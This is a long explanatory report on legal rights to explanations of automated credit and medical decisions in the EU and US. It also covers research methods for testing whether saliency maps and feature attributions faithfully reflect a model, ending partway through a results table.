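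The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on a dispute over the explanation of an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, indicated that she could not afford it. When she asked why, the firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit. The explanation was vague, and it seemed to describe a different assessment from the one that had led to the refusal.

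The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to the real assessment. If that assessment differed from the one the firm had described to her, the firm had to explain how it had reached the real result.

The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand. The Court held that a firm can't just hand over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be intelligible enough. The person must be able to tell which of her data the system used. The firm has this duty even if its model is complicated.

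The Court suggested that one acceptable explanation would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the Court seems to regard that level of detail as enough for someone who wants to contest a decision.

A bare list of SHAP values would probably fail this test. A value of −0.20 for income makes sense only relative to the model's average prediction, which the applicant doesn't know, and she can't tell from it how much more she would have had to earn to be approved. A lender could use the values to write a clear sentence about income, but would first have to check that the sentence was true of the model.

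The applicant will find it much harder to check the explanation herself. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that the applicant could compare them with her own. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court found that an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk was incompatible with the GDPR. A firm therefore can't refuse outright, but the applicant may get an explanation that only the authority or court can verify.

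The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*, which held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. This is why the scoring firm owed the explanation in the Austrian case, even though it was the phone company that refused the contract. The right usually doesn't cover a diagnosis that a radiologist makes after reading the film herself.

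The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers further rights when automated processing plays any part in a credit assessment. They can ask for a clear explanation of its logic and for a person to review the decision. Member states were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. The GDPR may change too. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the European Parliament was still working on separate amendments to data protection law in May 2026.

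### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, while Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices. Under the Act, the company that supplies a system is its provider, and the organization that uses it is its deployer.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, but this wording does not oblige a provider to add such features. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A heat map could help radiologists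 interpret the output, but one that made them accept wrong results would work against the requirement on over-reliance. Both articles are meant to give professionals information they can act on, and neither gives the patient or the loan applicant an explanation.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of an AI system listed in Annex III. The right applies when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions in which a person had the final say, but it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

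The text of Article 86 requires less explanation of the model than the Austrian judgment does. A bank could plausibly satisfy it by stating that the score was one of three considerations, that the loan officer gave it the most weight, and that the applicant's debts were the deciding issue. The wording does not clearly require the bank to establish why the model produced that score. A list of attributions would not be enough, because it leaves out what the loan officer did. Medical devices fall under Annex I, which Article 86 does not cover, so a patient can't use it to demand an explanation of the software that flagged her X-ray.

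The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the requirements for Annex III systems, including Articles 13 and 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. For Annex I products, including most medical imaging software, the requirements start on 2 August 2028.

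It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The amendments delay only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that other obligations concerning high-risk systems keep their dates. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation already applies.

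Two other provisions make it doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the delayed sections. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already in use when those sections start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Every credit model in use today falls into this group and could remain exempt after 2027 if it stays the same. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Someone refused a loan this month should therefore rely on the GDPR and consumer credit law. A bank that plans to replace its model in 2028 should design for Article 86 now.

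### Principal reasons in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. They must also give reasons when they close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit. The same rules apply whether a person, a simple scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

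The reasons a lender gives for denying credit "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. It can't leave out a principal reason, and if the real reason isn't on the sample form, it can't tick the nearest one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied this last point to AI models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023). According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's summary, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the sample form's checklist would often not be enough for such models.

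The official interpretations of Regulation B give the example of a lender whose system counted the age of an applicant's car against her. The lender has to disclose "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. Congress wanted applicants to be able to correct mistakes and improve their chances, but lenders must disclose the actual factor even when it helps with neither.

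A list of attributions can come closer to meeting this duty than a heat map can, because it ranks named factors, but the list must still be accurate. An endnote in the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) says that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. The circular concludes that a lender may not use a model if the model prevents the lender from giving accurate reasons.

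The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), an entry in the National Consumer Law Center's library. It was one of 67 guidance documents the Bureau withdrew that day. The circular's page on the Bureau's website doesn't mention the withdrawal, so readers can easily mistake the circular for current policy. The withdrawal left the statute, Regulation B and its official interpretations in place, and these contain everything quoted above except the endnote. The endnote's reasoning also still holds, because a lender that can't tell whether its stated reasons are accurate can't know whether it is obeying the law.

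Liput (2026) writes in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the Bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on this subject in May 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk management tools to lenders. Liput's description matches the 2022 circular so closely that the claim may be an error, and a lender should not cite Circular 2026-03 without a copy from the Bureau.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's amendment of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to the notice of reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group. A notice may still reveal that a lender used a factor that disadvantages a protected group, but the regulation no longer gives the applicant a claim based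 on that effect alone. This makes the notice less useful against discrimination.

Lenders still have reason to examine the factors they use. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. Some states are also adding their own requirements. In Colorado, from 1 January 2027, banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection. However, showing customers the data doesn't explain the decision, because a customer who receives 200 data fields can find a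 wrong address but can't tell which fields led to the refusal.

### One refused loan under both sets of rules

Suppose a lender's computer refuses a loan without human involvement. Its model is a simple scorecard that adds up points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 600. The applicant has 570.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
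| Income | 150 | 155 | 200 |
| Debt payments | 120 | 150 | 140 |
| Time in current job | 130 | 150 | 135 |
| Payment history | 170 | 150 | 175 |
| Total | 570 | 605 | 650 |

A US lender has to decide which factors are the principal reasons. Under the official interpretations, it can compare the applicant with applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. She falls furthest short of them on debt payments (30 points) and time in her job (20 points). The lender can also compare her with all applicants, in which case her largest shortfalls are in income (50 points) and debt payments (20 points). Both lists are accurate, and a lender that gives two reasons could lawfully send either one. The choice of comparison group affects the answer, as the choice of baseline does in integrated gradients, but the applicant never sees which group the lender used.

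With the first comparison, the US notice might read:

> We cannot approve your application. The principal reasons are that your debt payments are too high for your income and that you have not been in your current job long enough.

An EU lender following the Court's suggestion would write something different:

> Our computer system refused your application. It gave you points for your income, debt payments, time in your current job and payment history. You had 570 points and needed 600. If your debt payments had been €600 a month instead of €900, you would have had 600 points. You can send us your comments, ask a member of staff to review the decision, and contest it.

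The US lender normally has to give the applicant its notice within 30 days of a complete application, although it may instead tell her how to request the reasons. The EU applicant may have to ask for her explanation, and the lender normally has a month to reply. If the US lender used a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file, it must also name the company that supplied the report. Another federal law may entitle the US applicant to a list of the main factors that lowered her credit score. Sending that list doesn't fulfil the duty to explain the refusal, because the lender may have based its decision on something else.

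The EU letter is easier to act on. It gives the applicant a target, and if she actually pays only €600 a month, she can see that the lender has the wrong figure. The US notice tells her that her debts are a problem but not how large a reduction would have been enough, so she might reduce her payments by €100 a month, apply again and still be refused. But the EU letter doesn't reveal that her short time in the job also lowered her score. If the lender had picked a different counterfactual, such as a higher income, she would have had a different idea of why she was refused. I think the best letter would list the main factors and at least one change that would have led to approval.

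If the lender used a neural network, the US notice would be harder to write than the EU one. The lender could still check the EU notice's counterfactual by rerunning the model. To find the principal reasons for the US notice, it would have to replace the scorecard's points with attributions, which vary with the method used to compute them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a US bank's procedure for ranking possible lists of reasons by a type of Shapley value. They argue that the purpose of the notice justifies only some of the choices made in that procedure.

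### Clinical software that a doctor can check

Since 2016, the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from its definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Vendors may still sell software that doesn't meet this condition, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device.

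Among its other conditions, the exclusion requires that the software not analyze medical images. The hospital's tool looks for pneumothorax on X-rays, so it is a device however good its heat map is. The exclusion can cover software that, for example, reads a patient's diagnoses and test results and suggests treatments from a published guideline.

In its guidance on this exclusion, revised in January 2026, the FDA calls for a plain-language description of the software's logic, the data behind it and how well it performed in validation. The doctor should also be able to see the patient information that a recommendation depends on. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify because the doctor would have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. The revision relaxed the FDA's position on software that recommends a single option. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules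 against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

A list of attributions would probably not be enough on its own. It might show a doctor that a kidney test contributed most to a warning, and she could check the test result. But she could not work out from the list whether that result justifies the warning, which is the judgment she is supposed to make independently under the law. A link to the relevant guideline and the patient's values would be more useful, provided that the software derived its recommendation from them. Clinical trials would be needed to find out whether any of these displays leads to better decisions.

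### Machine output in court

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony in US federal courts to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A party could try to avoid this requirement by presenting a model's output without an expert. In response, the judiciary's rules committee proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standard if Rule 702 would have covered it coming from a witness. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the normal procedure, the rule could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, if approved.

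The proposal would require proof of reliability but would not give anyone a right to an explanation. For a face-matching system, the most relevant evidence would be its error rate on images like those in the case. A heat map over the eyes would add little, since it can look convincing even when the match is wrong. It could help show that the system applied its method reliably to the images in the case, but only if the party presenting it could prove that the map was faithful.

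## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers can't directly check whether a heat map is faithful, because they don't already know which parts of an X-ray, for example, produced the model's score. Instead, they change the model or its input in a way that should affect the explanation or the score, and check whether it does. It makes sense to run the quickest tests first, because a method that fails them isn't worth testing further.

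### Randomizing the weights

Everything a model learned in training is in its weights. Replacing the weights with random numbers leaves the model unable to recognize anything, so an explanation of what it learned should change drastically. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps change this way. They randomized the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the heatmaps with the originals at each stage.

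Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when parts of the network were randomized, as they should. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same picture however much of the network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any model. A viewer could easily find such a map convincing, because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird".

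Visual inspection was also a poor guide to integrated gradients. The shape of a bird remained visible in these maps after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, which keeps features of the photograph in the map. But the signs of the map's values had become arbitrary, and when the comparison took them into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

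Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorize its training images, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. If a heatmap for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Later work made these results less decisive. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that random noise easily passes the weight test, because the usual similarity measure depends on whether two maps vary together, and two maps of random noise don't. They also found that Guided Backprop, which fails the weight test, clearly beats plain gradients when explanations are tested by covering parts of the image and measuring how the model's score changes.

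An explanation map can look similar before and after randomizing only a model's upper layers, partly because the lower layers remain intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank both times. Moderate similarity between the two maps therefore does not prove that the explanation method has failed. This reasoning does not apply to a map that stays much the same when every layer is randomized.

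The choice of images also matters, because a map can mark the only object in a picture regardless of what the model has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both marked the correct object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network.

A hospital should therefore ask for this test with all the layers randomized, on films where the candidates are in different places, such as a pneumothorax on one side and a pacemaker on the other. If the map doesn't change, the hospital should reject it. If it does, the hospital can move on to the next test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task.

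### Repeating the explanation

The simplest test of repeatability is to run the same explanation method twice on the same result. A gradient is the same each time, but SHAP and LIME usually use random samples, so their scores vary between runs. Using more samples reduces the variation.

The next step is to change the input very slightly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the largest change in the explanation $\Phi$ of a model $f$ over all inputs $y$ within a small distance $r$ of the original input $x$:

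$$\mathrm{SENS}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\lVert y-x\rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x)\rVert.$$

A lower value is better, but an explanation that is identical for every input scores zero, and an edge detector would also score well. Repeatability is therefore useful only if the method has already passed the randomization test.

Retraining is the most demanding version of this test. Training twice on the same data from different random starting weights produces models that are about equally accurate but not identical. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) therefore trained five networks for every condition they compared in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

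If two models give a film the same score but their heatmaps differ, either the heatmap method is unstable or the models rely on different evidence. A tester can check by covering the area marked for model A and running both models again. If the score falls much further in model A, the heatmaps probably reflect a real difference between the models. If it falls equally in both, at least one of the heatmaps is incomplete.

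A map that changes with the model's starting weights describes only one version of the software, even if the change reflects a real difference between versions. It can't support a general statement about what pneumothorax looks like. An update could also change the explanations without changing the accuracy, so the hospital has to repeat its tests after each update.

### Removing the marked parts

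The most direct test is to remove the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and run the model again. If those parts mattered, the score should fall. A tester can also start from a blurred image and restore its parts in order of attribution, highest first. If the explanation matches the model, the score should rise quickly.

Removing part of an image means replacing it with something else, and the result is usually unnatural. An X-ray with a gray square over one lung resembles nothing in the training data. If the model's score drops, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strangeness of the image, and the drop alone isn't enough to tell which.

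Hooker and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when altered images are unlike those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with a constant value. A network trained on normal photographs had an accuracy of 76.68% on clean images and 0.5% on the damaged ones. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images evidently still contained most of the information, and the first network failed on them mainly because they were unfamiliar.

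"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" proposes a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR. The tester computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average color, trains new networks on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. If the attribution method is good, accuracy should fall sharply, because the replaced pixels contained information the networks need.

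An artificial example shows the advantage of retraining. Hooker and colleagues made data with 16 variables, of which only four were informative, and ranked those four last, which is the worst possible ranking. When they removed variables in that order without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy did not fall until they had removed 75% of the variables and reached the informative ones.

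On three large image collections, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine maps from several noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

That success may be partly due to the shape of the maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in a standard collection. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they removed a single random rectangle, although neither choice used any information from a model. They then blurred heatmaps, which can't add information about the model, and the ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects, so these methods probably benefited from the same bias.

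ROAR has two further limits for decision-makers. It tests newly trained networks instead of the one the hospital has bought, and, as *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out, it concerns which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not to a specific prediction. Researchers can use it alongside other tests to compare methods, but it can't validate the map for an individual patient.

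For a single film, controls are a better remedy. The tester covers the marked area, then covers areas of the same size and shape elsewhere on the film with the same filling. All of these altered films are unnatural, so a much larger fall in the model's output for the marked area than for the others is better evidence than the fall alone. The tester should then repeat the comparison with a second filling, such as a blurred copy of the area, because a result that depends on the filling is weak evidence about the lung.

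### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the result in question, and let $R$ be the set of features the explanation marks. Write $x^R$ for the input with only those features kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with them removed. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that highlight passages of text, define two measures:

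$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when it receives only the features that the explanation marks as important, so it should be low. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, and it should be high. DeYoung and colleagues treat both measures separately from agreement with passages that people marked, which measures plausibility.

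Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, applies to attributions, where every feature has a number. The tester draws random changes $I$ to the input and compares the change in score that the attribution $\phi$ predicts with the actual one:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Low infidelity is better. The formula leaves the choice of changes to the tester.

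These measures can give different results even for a very simple model. Suppose a model's score for a film starts at 0.1. The score gains 0.6 if the film shows sign $a$ (the edge of a collapsed lung) or sign $b$ (no lung markings beyond that edge), with nothing extra for both. It gains 0.2 if the film has mark $c$, which a particular hospital prints. A film with all three scores 0.9.

| Marked features | Score with only these | Sufficiency (low is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
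|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $a$ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

$\{a\}$ ranks above $\{c\}$ on sufficiency but below it on comprehensiveness. Both rankings are correct. Sign $a$ alone is enough for a high score, but removing it changes nothing because $b$ is still there. The printed mark $c$ contributes little, but it is the only single feature whose removal lowers the score. A radiologist checking the finding would rather see $a$, while an auditor looking for shortcut cues needs to see $c$.

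Marking $a$ and $b$ together scores well on both measures, but so does marking everything, which explains nothing. Only explanations of the same size can therefore be compared fairly. DeYoung and colleagues also average the measures over several sizes, from the top 1% of a text to the top 50%.

### Why explanation methods disagree

Occlusion and Shapley values rank the features in opposite orders on the same example. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and reports how much the score drops. The drops are 0 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and 0.2 for $c$, so the printed mark, $c$, ranks first. The Shapley values, with the absence of all three features as the reference, are 0.3 for $a$, 0.3 for $b$ and 0.2 for $c$, so the mark ranks last.

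Infidelity can't establish which explanation matches the model better, because the result depends on which changes the tester uses. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the occlusion scores have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.06. If the tester removes all three at once, the model's score falls by 0.8. The Shapley values predict this exactly, but the occlusion scores predict a fall of 0.2, so their infidelity is 0.36.

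Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. The attribution with the lowest infidelity is the gradient for very small changes to one feature, occlusion for removing one feature at a time, and the Shapley value for removing random groups of features, weighted in a particular way. Each method therefore best answers a different question about the model, and people who see two conflicting maps should ask which question they have. Averaging the maps doesn't help. In the example, it would give 0.15, 0.15 and 0.2, which is wrong for both questions.

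No list of scores for individual features could describe this model fully, since removing $a$ or $b$ alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 0.6. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Here, a score of 0.6 for the two lung signs together and 0.2 for the mark would be much more informative, although someone has to find the right groups.

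### Choosing a measure for a bank's credit notices

Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. They then rewrote eight published measures in a common form to show where they differ. Every measure involves three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs the tester runs through the model.
- **Assessment:** what counts as a favorable response, such as a large fall in the score.
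- **Aggregation:** how the tester combines the responses, for instance by averaging them or by computing a correlation.

One proposed reason that measures of faithfulness disagree is that faithfulness requires an explanation's claim about the model to be true but leaves open what the claim is. For example, a highlighted area can mean that the score depends on that area, or that the area alone would be enough to produce the score. The way people use the explanation has to determine which meaning applies.

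The specification for the hospital's X-ray tool states that covering the marked area would bring the score below the alert threshold. The hospital therefore needs a measure like comprehensiveness, and the explanation passes if the score falls below that threshold. The specification does not state what to cover the area with, or whether the claim must hold for every film or only for most.

Shanklin and colleagues use as their case study a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for choosing the reasons given in credit notices. The procedure groups related variables into factors and compares the applicant with a reference profile of someone the bank would approve. It then uses Baseline Shapley (B-Shap), a kind of Shapley value, to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

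The notice should tell a refused applicant why she fell short of approval, so the reference should generally be someone who only just qualified. This choice also fits one of the two comparisons in the official interpretations of Regulation B. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published example used a favorable profile, with every variable at the 75th percentile.

How to treat joint effects is much less clear. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the predicted risk of default only when they occur together. The figures below are in log-odds, the scale the bank's model uses for that risk.

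| Factor | B-Shap share | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for her credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

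Ranking by the last column would not always solve the problem. If the penalty applied when either factor was bad, as with the two lung signs, improving only one would achieve nothing, so the notice would name neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and its purposes favor a reference near the approval line but don't determine how to rank joint effects. They leave justifying the other two choices, assessment and aggregation, to future work. A cautious lender could compute both rankings and have a person review the applications where they differ.

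### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot show

A positive attribution does not reliably show that increasing the variable would raise the score, though people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this inference can be no better than guessing.

Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects of its variables, each variable gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

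The problem appears even in a model with one variable. Suppose two lenders score applicants by income alone, and both models give 0.3 at the baseline income of €20,000 and 0.5 at an applicant's income of €40,000. Completeness requires an attribution of +0.2 in both cases. The first model's score rises steadily with income. The second model's score climbs to 0.6 at €35,000 and then falls, passing through 0.5 at €40,000. A slightly higher income would therefore raise the applicant's score with the first lender and lower it with the second, even though the attributions are identical.

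In general, suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the applicant's value, such as "rising" and "falling". Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the model and flips a coin has 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

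The proof needs two assumptions. The variable must be able to take a range of values around the applicant's, and some of the baseline data must fall outside that range. The possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behavior near the applicant with different straight-line behavior further away. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second assumption.

The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, and real training might rarely produce models like the second lender's. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME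 sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The results for tables are more relevant to a lender. For images, the researchers treated each pixel as a separate variable and changed one pixel at a time. A radiologist cares about whole areas of a film, so these results are less useful for judging heat maps in practice.

The theorem doesn't rule out every use of attributions. They describe linear models correctly. A gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, but a loan applicant usually wants to know the effect of a larger one. Grad-CAM doesn't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but that isn't evidence that Grad-CAM is reliable. SHAP values still satisfy their definition, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions of how the model's output would change if the inputs changed.

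Anyone who can run the model can also test a change directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this would take for ten variables, such as ten pixels of a printed mark, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 runs, a feasible number for an auditor with the model file, would detect a meaningful dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

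### A test plan with stopping rules

The plan below is for testing the claim in the hospital's specification. The hospital should choose the films, fillings and pass marks before anyone sees a map.

| Test | Procedure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Explain the same films twice, then again after tiny changes to the brightness. | The marked area moves, and more samples don't fix it. |
| Randomize | Replace all the weights and explain the same films, including some with a drain or pacemaker away from the finding. | The maps are about as similar to the originals as two maps from the trained model are to each other. |
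| Retrain | Train five models from different starting weights and compare their maps. | The maps differ, and covering the marked areas doesn't confirm that the models differ. |
| Remove | On 200 alerts, cover the marked area and matching control areas, using two fillings. | The score too often stays above the threshold, the control areas have the same effect, or the result depends on the filling. |
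| Compare | Run a second attribution method that answers the same question. | The methods mark different areas, and neither predicts the effect of covering them. |

The hospital needs to decide what failure rate counts as "too often." If it accepts a rate of up to 10%, then 10 failures in 200 alerts would be good enough, because the true rate is unlikely to be above about 9%. With 15 failures, the true rate could be as high as 12%, and the hospital should stop or test more films.

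Before rejecting a map at the removal stage, the tester should check for redundant evidence. If the model works like the example with signs $a$ and $b$, covering one correctly marked sign will leave the score high, but covering both will lower it. The map still fails the hospital's specification, but the vendor may be able to fix it by marking larger areas.

Most hospitals can run the repeat and removal tests themselves if the software accepts altered films, but only the vendor can run the tests that require randomizing or retraining the model. If the vendor won't provide the results of those tests, the hospital should treat the map as untested and switch it off.

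After a method fails, testers also shouldn't keep retrying on the same films until something passes. If five useless methods each have a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. Testers should therefore test each new method, and each new setting of an old one, on films that nobody has used to choose it.

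## How heatmaps performed where the right answer was known

The tests in the previous section work even when nobody knows what a model relies on. In the experiments below, researchers compared heatmaps with a known answer, either an outline of the disease on each X-ray or a shortcut cue they had planted and trained the model to use. An outline shows where the disease is but not what the model used, so only planted cues directly test whether a heatmap is faithful. Outlines still matter because many people use heatmaps to find disease.

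### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (10,675 images) and one for pneumonia (14,863 images). They trained convolutional networks to recognize each condition and applied four criteria:

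- **Localization:** how well the map matches the outlines of pneumothorax, or the boxes around pneumonia, that came with the images.
- **Sensitivity to random weights:** whether the map changes when random numbers replace what the network learned.
- **Repeatability:** how similar the maps are for two separately trained networks of the same design.
- **Reproducibility:** how similar they are for two networks of different designs.

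The localization score treats each pixel as a yes-or-no prediction of disease, and a perfect map scores 1. For the low benchmark, Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines in the training and validation images into a single mask. This mask is the same for every patient and uses no model, so a heatmap that can't beat it is no better at locating disease than a guess based on where the disease usually is. The high benchmark was a network trained specifically to draw the outlines or boxes.

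| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions, was the only method to beat the average mask. Grad-CAM did not beat the average mask on either collection. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad's maps matched the boxes better when the network's weights were random than when the network was trained.

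The next table shows which collections each method passed on. For repeatability and reproducibility, the pass mark was a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Beats the average mask | Changes with random weights | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
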